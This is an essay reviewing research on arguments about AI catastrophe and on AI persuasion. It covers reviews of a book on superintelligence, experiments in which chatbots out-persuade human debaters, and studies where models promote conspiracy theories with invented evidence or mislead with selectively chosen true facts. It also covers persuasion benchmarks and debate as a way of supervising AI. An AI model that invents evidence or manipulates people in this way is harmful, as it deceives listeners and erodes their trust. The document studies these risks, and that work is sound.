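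A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, calling such talk "fearmongering". It suggested that stories of all-powerful machines help technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. Yampolskiy thinks the same industry benefits when people dismiss the risk. Both could be right, since a company may like its products to seem powerful and still dislike safety rules. But if commercial interest could explain either the warnings or the dismissals, we can't use it to tell which are mistaken. People can also use a story about motives to dismiss anything they already disagree with, much as Yudkowsky warned they can by calling opponents clever arguers.

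In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price criticises the editorial. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we should take it seriously, and that *Nature* had nothing like the expertise needed to rule this one out. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk. The sceptical forecasters' median of 0.12% is 12,000 times that rate, and many of them regarded their own estimates as worryingly high.

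Price's principle helps explain why complete rebuttals are rare. A critic who shows that one step in the argument is doubtful may have shown that catastrophe is unlikely, but that isn't enough to show we can ignore it. The principle doesn't make catastrophe any more likely, though, so a listener estimating its probability shouldn't count the difficulty of ruling it out as evidence for it.

### Who has engaged since 2023

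In May 2023, many leading AI scientists and the heads of several AI companies signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most prominent researchers. Such researchers didn't depend on the rationalist community for their careers, and some stood to lose if governments restricted AI. If *Nature* is right that the warnings help companies, the executives' signatures are weaker evidence than they seem, but this applies less to scientists outside the companies.

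Surveys of researchers also help, because they include people who didn't choose to follow the argument to the end. Field cites a survey of thousands of AI authors in which roughly 40% put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%. In his own survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% also thought people generally overstate them.

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which gave the critics a convenient target. They argue that if anyone uses something like current techniques to build a superintelligence, a system smarter than humanity collectively, everyone on Earth will die.

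Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, examines Yudkowsky and Soares's argument in detail, including their online replies to objections. Kraus thinks they haven't settled how hard it is to give an AI system the goals its makers intend, whether a system with other goals would actually defeat humanity, or what would happen before anyone built one. For example, they compare training an AI to evolution, which gave humans a taste for ice cream that doesn't help them survive or reproduce. Kraus replies that no engineer could pause evolution, test the results and make changes. He also finds parts of their fictional takeover implausible, such as a company releasing an extraordinarily capable system without real safety testing. He still considers even a small chance of extinction arguably too high.

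Collier, in *More Was Possible*, is harsher, although she says that she too takes the danger from superintelligent AI seriously. She thinks the book's argument depends on a sudden jump from systems below human ability to systems far above it, so that nobody can learn from earlier mistakes. The book spends two sentences of its introduction on this idea and doesn't defend it. Yudkowsky said, in response to an earlier version of her review, that his argument doesn't need such a jump, but Collier disagrees. She also notes that the chapter on why a superintelligence would kill us answers five objections, all of which people were already making in 2008. If so, readers who are new to the subject will see the authors rebut several objections and won't know that newer ones exist.

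Some reviewers had more to say about the writing. Transformer's *Book Review* calls the book a needed wake-up call but a chore to read. One review excerpted in Book Marks' *5 Reviews You Need to Read This Week* (2025) calls it "less a manual than a polemic" and criticizes it for leaving out other reasons to oppose AI, such as job losses and environmental damage. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* says the only question that matters is whether the book's central claim is correct.

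Supporters of AI safety had their own reason to be uncritical. Collier says her community was tempted to embrace the book because anything that draws attention to AI risk seems good. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Alexander describes a disagreement between MIRI and more moderate advocates over how to present the danger. Each side sincerely believes its own position and also thinks, "coincidentally", that its message is better public relations.

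These few reviews can't represent everyone who read the book, but the two that examine the argument most closely come from people who already accepted much of it. Collier belongs to the worried community, and Kraus used to work at the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. We would expect this from Trammell's model, since the people best able to criticise an argument's last steps are those who followed it that far. Engagement therefore looks less lopsided than it did when Sempere wrote, but mainly because people who believe in some AI risk now argue publicly with people who think doom is nearly certain. People who reject an early step still rarely examine the later ones. The sceptical forecasters did, but only after researchers recruited them to do it.

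## Can AI argue for falsehoods as convincingly as for truths?

Writing a careful argument takes time, and many critics of the case for AI risk had little reason to spend it. A language model can argue either side of almost any question in seconds, so a user can choose a conclusion in advance and have the model act as a clever arguer for it, producing as many arguments as the user wants. How badly this can mislead people depends partly on whether the model is more convincing when its conclusion is true, which researchers call a truth advantage. Several teams have looked for one by having an AI model talk to one person at a time, with no opponent.

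### AI against champion debaters

In text conversations, leading models now persuade people better than skilled humans do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader who tried to raise the rating, and rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, and the table gives the rise in agreement compared with that group.

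| Human persuaders | Rise in agreement after talking to them (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They helped choose the policies, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Among listeners who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders.

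The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, see how much each of their conversations had changed the listener's view, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. After eight hours with the tool, they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. The AI was still 4.1 points more persuasive.

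The gap closed only when the researchers limited the AI to roughly the coached debaters' message length and speed. It then did no better than the debaters, give or take 1.7 points. Normally, the AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds.

These limits also cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The AI made many more points than a champion debater, so it may not have argued each point any better.

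The data don't show why more claims persuade people. Each claim may add a little, or listeners may take a long list as a sign of a strong case, as some people did in Petty and Cacioppo's experiment with three and nine arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that a persuader who makes more claims is more likely to hit on one that appeals to the particular listener. If so, the AI tries out many arguments during the conversation, as the arguer with 100 drafts did beforehand.

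Listeners did little to screen out false claims. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People whose partner made a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to say their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). This is consistent with the earlier finding that tuning chatbots for persuasion makes them less accurate. But whether a country should adopt a policy isn't simply a matter of fact, so these experiments can't show whether a false conclusion is harder to argue for than a true one.

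### Conspiracy theories, for and against

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory she was unsure about and rated her belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose rating was between 25 and 75. A model then argued for or against the theory, at random, and the participant rated her belief again. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so a model arguing for a theory was nearly always arguing for a falsehood.

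The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model:

| Model and instructions | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, free to invent evidence | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o, free to invent evidence | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

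In the first two experiments, the difference between arguing for and against was small enough to be chance. The first experiment's margin of error allows for an average truth advantage of at most about one point. People who heard the case for their theory also trusted AI more afterward. In those two experiments, they rated the arguments as stronger and more informative than people rated the case against. The ratings leaned slightly the other way when the researchers pooled all four experiments and kept only the conversations in which the model followed its instructions.

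Large changes of mind were more common among people who heard the case against their theory, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of them moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguing for a theory mostly made people think there might be something in it, while arguing against it led a smaller number to more or less give it up. Costello and colleagues noticed this only after seeing the data, but it happened again in the fourth experiment. The truth may therefore help arguers change someone's mind completely, even if it doesn't help them on average.

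Corrections worked well. The researchers told people who had heard the case for a theory that the AI had probably given them false information, and a second AI conversation then rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, one participant began 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. His confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o gave him fabricated evidence, then fell to 10% after the correction. But few corrections in ordinary life are this good. This one came within minutes, from a system with access to the whole conversation, and participants had been told that the first AI had probably misled them.

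### An arguer who may not lie

GPT-4o raised belief in the theories by 11.9 points when it was allowed to invent evidence, but by 4.6 points when it was told to use only accurate arguments. Its arguments against the theories remained almost as persuasive under that instruction. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to argue for a theory, it didn't. It often began by setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing the other side. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in those conversations, which implies a rise of nearly 8 points in the other 85%, about two-thirds of the rise when the model could lie.

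In those conversations, GPT-4o behaved much like the clever arguer at the diamond auction. It could pick suggestive facts and leave out their context, which Costello and colleagues call "paltering" (using true statements to mislead), but it mostly didn't invent facts. The automated fact-check rated about 6% of its claims as false, down from 23%. Even when the model was free to lie, it could persuade people without lying much. In the first two experiments, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points.

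Under the soundness-plus-error model, we should expect a false claim to lose more persuasiveness than a true one when the arguer has to stick to the facts, because it has fewer good arguments in its favor. The size of the loss is less certain. The researchers recruited participants for the third experiment separately, and they were about 11 years younger on average than those in the second, so the comparison is less reliable than if participants had been randomly assigned to the two experiments.

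The fourth experiment used newer models and again allowed them to invent evidence. When they argued for a theory, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. When they argued against one, Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3. About 41% of Claude's claims in favor of the theories were false, compared with 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's, so the models that invented more weren't more persuasive when arguing for them.

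The other model, GPT-5.2, mostly didn't follow instructions to argue for the theory. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of those conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. Belief fell by 14.0 points on average. That is good news about this model, but the other three were also commercial products with their normal safeguards in place, and they followed instructions in 88% to 97% of cases.

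Participants in this experiment also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. The case against a theory cut the proportion who would share a post supporting it by 24 percentage points and raised the proportion who would share a post opposing it by 22. The case for a theory had much less effect. No model raised the proportion who would share a supporting post by more than 9 points, and even the largest increase could be due to chance. People may worry about their reputations if they post something that turns out to be false. If real posts follow the same pattern, word of mouth would filter out some of the falsehoods that people privately find plausible, though Heath's work on urban legends suggests that it wouldn't filter out the disgusting ones.

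### Advisers who are always wrong

People often go back to the same AI system, which might teach them how far to trust it. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), using 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts that people get right about half the time. Each participant answered the questions alone and then discussed five of them with an adviser, which was an AI model in most of the experiments. The adviser argued for an assigned answer and was allowed to use false information. In the first four conversations, some advisers always argued for the right answer and others always argued for the wrong one. The researchers then looked at how much this record affected the fifth conversation.

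In the third of the four experiments, the last question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and all the advisers argued for the wrong answer to it. The table shows how often participants switched to that answer after a conversation.

| | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Participants saw the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
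| Participants got no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no clear difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could be chance. The second experiment also gave no feedback, but its last question was one the participant was unsure about. On that question, 90% of people followed the adviser that had been right four times and 89% followed the one that had been wrong four times, even though they rated the bad adviser as wrong more often (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale).

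With feedback, people learned to resist an adviser that was always wrong and to trust one that was always right. When the researchers then had the trusted adviser argue for a wrong answer, it persuaded two-thirds of people to give up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. Their trust was reasonable, given what they had seen. An adviser's record is a guide to its next answer only if it keeps choosing answers in the same way, and the participants couldn't see that this had changed.

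Deference to a machine doesn't fully explain why participants switched answers. In the third experiment, 42% of those who had a conversation switched on the last question, compared with 17% of those who received only a one-line message stating an answer. AI advisers also didn't need time to build up trust. In the fourth experiment, where the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, people chose GPT-5's answer after 83% of conversations and the human's after 65%, and GPT-5 was already well ahead on the first question.

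The participants in the first three experiments were psychology students, so other people might be harder to convince. But the instructions warned all of them that the adviser might be wrong and told them to think critically.

### What the listener already knows

Jones and colleagues expected advisers to be more persuasive when they argued for the right answer. In the first two experiments, they weren't on the last question, which was always one the participant was unsure about. Truth mattered more when people were confident. The researchers then pooled data from all four experiments, using only conversations where the adviser's record couldn't distort the comparison. AI advisers persuaded 81% of the people who disagreed with them when they argued for the right answer and 71% when they argued for the wrong one.

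This advantage was larger for people who were more confident in their own answer beforehand, on a scale from 0% (no idea) to 100% (certain). The estimated truth advantage was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident and about 17 points for those who were 90% confident.

Nearly all of the difference came from people who had been right to begin with:

| Listener's original answer | AI's estimated success at 50% confidence | AI's estimated success at 90% confidence |
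|---|---|---|
| Right, so the AI argued for a falsehood | 82% | 60% |
| Wrong, so the AI argued for the truth | 83% | 77% |

The AI seems to have done better with true answers mainly because some people knew enough to reject its false ones. People who had little idea of the answer found it about equally convincing whether it argued for a true answer or a false one.

Some falsehoods are also hard to defend against anyone who thinks them through. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day was half the size it reached on day 10. The answer is day 9. When the AI had to argue for day 5, it conceded 54% of the time. It never conceded on 11 of the 30 questions.

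These results help explain why Costello and colleagues found no truth advantage on average. Their participants had rated their theories between 25 and 75, where 50 meant uncertain. On the scale that Jones and colleagues used, those ratings correspond to a confidence of at most 50%, a level at which arguing for the truth hardly helped an adviser. The experiment excluded people who were sure that a theory was false, many of whom would probably have resisted the case for it. It also excluded committed believers, who might have resisted the case against it.

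Humans did much worse than AI when arguing for false answers. In the fourth experiment's last conversation, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time when they argued for the right answer and 33% when they argued for the wrong one, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. GPT-5's lead was 13 points for true answers and 30 for false ones, though the experiment was too small to rule out chance as the cause of that difference. Human advisers did worst, at 26%, when they argued for a false answer they had rejected. If this is typical, listeners have had some protection because most people are bad at arguing for things they don't believe, and they lose that protection when the arguer is an AI.

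Earlier research had found a clearer truth advantage. In a quiz experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, which compared language models with people who could earn bonuses for persuading others, quiz takers accepted right answers much more often than wrong ones. Part of the reason may be that some quiz takers would have chosen the right answer without any help, whereas Jones and colleagues looked at people who had started out disagreeing with the adviser. Quiz takers may also know some of the answers well, and knowledge seems to produce the advantage. The persuaders in the two studies may also have differed in how free they were to lie. Jones's team explicitly allowed lying, and in the conspiracy experiments arguments for falsehoods were much less persuasive without that permission.

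### What a persuasion score measures

Most of these experiments report the average change in opinion, which can hide large differences between people. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for their opinion after every message from an AI persuader. About half of them moved only about 4 points out of 100. The others shifted substantially early on and then drifted part of the way back, ending about 44 points from where they started. The statistical method always sorts people into groups, so the line between them may be less sharp than it looks. Still, an average effect of 10 points could mean that everyone is slightly persuadable or that a minority is very persuadable, and these call for different precautions.

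Testing on people is slow and expensive, so developers often use AI models to simulate listeners. Moore and colleagues found that ordinary simulated listeners don't change their minds the way people do. Even a deliberately naive persuader shifted the simulated listeners' views. An AI judge rated a simulator as more like a person when it kept an explicit record of its beliefs and updated them by the rules of probability. The choice of simulator also affected how the persuaders ranked.

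Automated tests also disagree with one another. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published tests on the same fifteen models. In one test, the model tries to talk a simulated person into eating less meat, and in another it tries to get an AI to say a codeword without noticing. Seven different models came first in at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first in two and last in another. The average agreement between two tests was 0.25, where 1 means they rank the models identically and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. The researchers think random variation is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

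Refusals explain some of the disagreement between tests. If a model declines to manipulate someone, the researchers score the attempt as zero, the same as a failed attempt, which lowered the agreement between tests by about a quarter. The kind of task also seemed to matter. Tests of honest argument agreed moderately with one another, while tests of manipulation agreed neither with those nor with each other.

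Dementaviciute and colleagues compared automated tests, so their results don't directly undermine experiments on people. But their main point, that a persuasion score mixes ability with willingness, applies to those experiments too. In the conspiracy experiment, for example, GPT-5.2 lowered belief in theories it was supposed to promote. The experiment doesn't show how convincing the model would have been if it had cooperated, even though the result looks like an enormous truth advantage. The overall result matters to a person talking to the model as its developer released it, but someone worried about a future version with different training would want to know about its ability.

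### How long it lasts, and who is listening

Most of the persuasive effect wears off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from the policy experiments rated their opinions again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. AI had originally raised these people's agreement by 12.9 points, and 1.9 points remained. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers hadn't registered this follow-up in advance. Still, a small effect that lasts for months after a single conversation of about 15 minutes suggests that participants hadn't merely been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

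AI could also persuade people to donate money. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a company that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. Neither had a detectable effect about four and a half months later, when participants made the same decision about another £1. Giving away a small sum that a researcher has just provided is also easier than giving up one's own savings or switching one's vote.

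The participants in all these experiments had agreed to have a conversation, usually for money or course credit. Few voters would spend 14 minutes typing messages to a political campaign's chatbot, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that how many people encounter a message often matters more than how persuasive it is. They also acknowledge that people may respond differently to someone they know. Their rules may have held the human persuaders back, because the persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply. The debaters and canvassers normally work by speaking, so they might do better face to face.

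In other ways the experiments may understate the danger. People already choose to ask chatbots for advice, and as Jones and colleagues observe, they mostly ask about things they don't already know. On such questions, advisers arguing for the truth had almost no advantage. People also rarely get the quick feedback that taught participants to resist a bad adviser. And after a misleading conversation, they usually won't have a second one that goes through its false claims.

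## Does the truth win when both sides argue?

An adviser with no opponent gains little from being right if the listener knows little about the subject. People have long hoped that adding an opponent would change this. In *Areopagitica* (1644), a pamphlet against the licensing of books, John Milton imagined Truth wrestling with Falsehood and asked "who ever knew Truth put to the worse, in a free and open encounter?" In 1919 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the best test of truth is whether an idea can win acceptance in the competition of the market. Later writers called this the marketplace of ideas.

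John Stuart Mill claimed less, though people often cite him for the same view. In *On Liberty* (1859), he called the saying that truth always triumphs over persecution one of the "pleasant falsehoods". He thought truth's real advantage was that people would keep rediscovering it until it survived in some luckier period. He also wanted listeners to hear objections from people who believed them and would argue for them as hard as they could.

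Scott Alexander's *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, on Slate Star Codex, defends debate in reply to the journalist Tim Harford, who had written that a fiddly set of facts often fails to dislodge a bold lie and may even reinforce it. Alexander called logical debate an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right, whereas violence and rhetoric work equally well for either side. But LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons* quotes his qualification that debate has this advantage in ideal conditions, where everyone is charitable, intelligent and wise, which "may or may not ever happen in real life".

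### How the better case can lose

The soundness-plus-error model gives a rough idea of how much hearing an opponent helps a judge. Suppose again that arguments for the true claim vary in soundness and that every argument for the false claim has soundness 0. The judge hears the most persuasive of 100 arguments from each side and picks the claim whose argument looks stronger. If her errors in judging soundness vary as much as soundness does, she picks the true claim about 93% of the time. If they vary three times as much, she picks it about 59% of the time.

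Unequal resources can more than cancel this advantage. If the errors vary as much as soundness but the side with the false claim tries 10,000 arguments to its opponent's 100, the judge picks the true claim only about 30% of the time. Debate still favours the truth in this example, since the same resources would do more for the side that is right, but the other side usually wins because it has far more of them.

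Errors also tend to be quicker to state than to refute. The programmer Alberto Brandolini joked in 2013 that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it. Suppose each side has ten minutes. One side makes 20 bad claims at 30 seconds each, and the other needs two minutes to refute each one, so it can answer only five and leaves 15 unanswered. A listener who counts unanswered points will side with the first speaker. In the experiments with chatbots and debaters, speakers who made more claims were more persuasive.

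The opponent probably chose the five claims that were easiest to refute, so they are filtered evidence about the other 15. A listener who treats them as a fair sample may discount the rest too much. If she picked which claims the opponent should answer, she would have a fair sample, and five refutations out of five would be strong evidence against the whole list.

### Two partisans or one neutral investigator

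The competing sellers in Milgrom and Roberts's model already know the facts, but in most disputes someone has to look for them. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole argued in *Advocates* (1999) that two partisans may do this more cheaply than one neutral investigator. Their argument applies when a decision-maker can't see how hard anyone searched and can base pay only on the final decision.

Suppose a decision-maker is considering two opposite changes to a policy. She will make a change if she gets evidence only for that change, and will keep the policy if she gets evidence for both or neither. Searching for evidence on one side takes an investigator £100 worth of effort and succeeds 40% of the time. If a single investigator gets a bonus whenever the policy changes, searching one side earns the bonus 40% of the time. Searching both earns it only 48% of the time, because finding evidence for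 both leaves the policy unchanged. The second search adds 8 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least £1,250 to make it worthwhile. With a £1,250 bonus, the investigator earns £600 on average for £200 worth of effort. If each search succeeded at least half the time, no bonus would be large enough.

Two advocates, each paid only if her own side wins, have a simpler choice. An advocate who searches wins 24% of the time, and one who doesn't search never wins. A bonus of about £417 is enough to make each of them search, and together they are paid £200 on average. Neither minds that her opponent's evidence might cancel hers, because she doesn't have to look for it herself.

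Using advocates has a drawback for the decision-maker, since an advocate who finds evidence for the other side has a strong incentive to hide it. The argument for advocates also assumes that investigators work only for money. A scientist who wants to know the answer would look for evidence on both sides without a bonus.

Hyun Song Shin showed in 1998 that an adversarial procedure can beat an inquisitorial one, in which the arbitrator relies on her own enquiries, even if she is as well informed as the two parties are on average. The advantage comes from how she assigns the burden of proof. For example, suppose the parties are equally likely to be right, and that a claimant who is right can prove it 90% of the time, but a defendant who is right only 30% of the time. If neither produces proof, the arbitrator should rule for the defendant, because a claimant with a good case would probably have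 proved it. She is then right in 95% of cases. An investigator who found the truth 60% of the time, the average for the two parties, and otherwise guessed would be right in 80%.

Adding a speaker can also leave the receiver worse off. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, studied verifiable disclosure by senders who may have no evidence. If disclosure is costly, each sender discloses less when there is another sender. Suppose that a fact would raise the receiver's estimate to 0.50, that silence would leave it at 0.40, and that disclosing the fact costs the sender the equivalent of 0.08. On his own, he gains 0.10 by disclosing it, so he does. If he expects the other sender's evidence to raise the estimate to 0.44 on average even if he says nothing, he gains only 0.06 by disclosing, so he stays silent. The receiver gains the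 second sender's evidence, but Kartik and colleagues found cases in which she loses more than she gains, even when the senders want opposite things.

The effect reverses if hiding evidence, rather than disclosing it, costs money. Kartik and colleagues give the example of Honda, which American regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. With such penalties, each sender discloses more when there is a second sender, because the other's evidence makes his silence less effective. So competition among advocates works best alongside rules that punish concealment and keep disclosure cheap.

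These models don't allow lying, but Vaccari's does. In it, two fully informed opponents can misreport the facts, with a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. Each sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates, and the receiver learns only part of what they know. If the opponents are evenly matched and their reports conflict, she does best to follow the more extreme report, since faking it would have carried the larger penalty, though she will sometimes be wrong.

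### Groups that solve puzzles

Psychologists have seen truth win most clearly in small groups working on logic puzzles. In the Wason selection task, each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides might show E, K, 4 and 7. Participants choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. The right answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose E and 4 or just E.

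David Moshman and Molly Geil gave this task to American undergraduates in 1998. Only 9% of those who worked alone solved it, compared with 75% of the groups of five or six. If a group succeeded only when one of its members could have solved the task alone, we would expect about 40% of groups to succeed. Discussion must therefore have done more than spread one member's answer, unless far more of these 20 groups than expected happened to include someone who could solve the task alone.

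Emmanuel Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Hugo Mercier found in 2014 that the quality of the arguments explained groups' success on such problems better than the confidence of the people making them. Once someone points out that an E on the back of the 7 would break the rule, the others can check this themselves.

### True and false news

Online, people usually see a claim without its rebuttal. Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral studied about 126,000 chains of sharing on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, all about stories that fact-checkers had rated. In *The Spread of True and False News Online* (2018), they reported that people were 70% more likely to share false stories than true ones, and that true stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. False stories also seemed more novel, which may be why people shared them.

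Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalysed the data in 2021 and compared only chains of the same size. The differences in speed and shape almost vanished. This suggests that false stories spread in the same way as true ones and reached more people because they are somewhat more contagious. A small difference in contagiousness can greatly change the size of a chain. If each share leads to 0.90 further shares on average, a chain will average 10 shares in total, but at 0.95 it will average 20.

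Fact-checkers mostly choose stories that somebody doubts, so the data compare false rumours with true rumours and leave out ordinary true news that nobody questioned. People who share a story also may not believe it. Even with these limits, the data don't support the idea that truth does better merely because everyone is free to speak.

### Debate between AI systems

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed using debate to supervise AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. Two systems answer a question, take turns making short statements and try to convince a human judge, who rewards the winner. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, systems that train against each other should learn that honesty is the best strategy.

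The debate can be short because it follows a single line of disagreement. Suppose Alice claims that there are 80,000 prime numbers below one million, when there are really 78,498. Bob asks how many of them are below 500,000. Whatever Alice answers, she must be wrong about at least one half of the range, and Bob says which. They keep dividing the disputed part in two, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge can then catch the false claim about a million numbers by doing a few sums and testing that one number.

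Irving and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to show that, if both debaters argue perfectly, a judge limited to quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no mistakes. The researchers called the theorem an analogy and said that experiments are needed to find out whether debate works with people.

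In Irving and colleagues' own small experiment, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time without debaters and 88.9% of the time when two debaters, arguing for different digits, chose which pixels to reveal. The debaters couldn't fake a pixel, and the researchers say debate works only if the evidence it reveals can't be a lie.

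*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that in some debates, such as one about the solution to a set of equations, the most convincing answer is always the most accurate. This is less certain in a debate about which of two immigration policies is better for society.

### How accurate are the judges?

In early tests of debate, judges answered questions about long stories they hadn't read, and debates of one or two turns did not make them significantly more accurate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Julian Michael and colleagues, describes longer debates between people who could show the judge short quotations from the story. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, and 74% of the time after hearing from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes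 that many of the mistakes with a single adviser occurred because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

Khan and colleagues found that AI advisers in pairs became more useful when selected for persuasiveness. They also found that human judges were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the possible answers, and 88% of the time after an AI debate. The accuracy of AI judges rose from 48% to 76%.

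In both studies the debaters had read the story and the judge hadn't, so the judge may have benefited mainly from being shown the right passage. Two other studies tested debate on subjects where judges often hold mistaken opinions, rather than lacking a particular text. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge claims about the disease. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested judges on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life". Both teams asked judges for their answers before and after hearing from the AI systems. When judges heard a single adviser instead of a debate, the adviser argued for an assigned answer that was equally likely to be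 right or wrong.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| People, COVID-19 claims (Rahman and colleagues) | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| People, science and technology (Carro and colleagues) | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, science and technology (Carro and colleagues) | 85.3% → 78.9% | 84.4% → 76.6% |

In Carro's experiment, people's accuracy improved with debate but not with a single adviser, although the two groups started at different levels of accuracy. Their final scores were only 9 points apart, which could be chance, since the 507 participants were split across five conditions. Rahman and colleagues have stronger evidence for debate's advantage, but each of their participants judged several claims, so the 896 sessions provide less information than 896 separate people would.

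In Rahman's data, about half of the people who started with the right answer switched when a single adviser argued for a wrong one. Among people with mainstream views, 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser ended in a switch from right to wrong, compared with 8.6% of debates. The opponent helped mainly by keeping people from abandoning correct answers.

Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell by an amount that could be due to chance. When Carro and colleagues told Claude to start with a particular belief, debate tended to entrench it. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% if the belief was true and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% if it was false. The human judges held to their initial beliefs less firmly. Rahman and colleagues, however, found that AI judges imitating people of various backgrounds were right 78.5% of the time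 after a debate, more often than the people they imitated.

Letting judges talk to one another didn't make them more accurate. In Carro's experiment, people who had read a debate were right 63.0% of the time before discussing it with other judges and 62.2% afterwards. Combining their separate votes, with more weight for confident judges, gave the best result, 65.3%. In panels of three copies of the same AI model, a lone judge who was right switched to the majority's answer more often (25.8%) than a lone judge who was wrong (17.7%). In panels of different models, lone judges who were wrong switched more often. The judges were discussing the same debate with no new evidence, and usually had nothing like the 7 card to prove an answer, so they mostly agreed on whatever the majority already believed.

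### Tricks that work for either side

Debate also doesn't remove the rewards for rhetoric. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AI systems argue over who was guilty in short detective stories with known solutions. In most of the debates, one side argued normally while the other used a rhetorical technique, such as padding its speeches, using jargon, slipping in logical fallacies or planting an early impression meant to stick. Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the real culprit.

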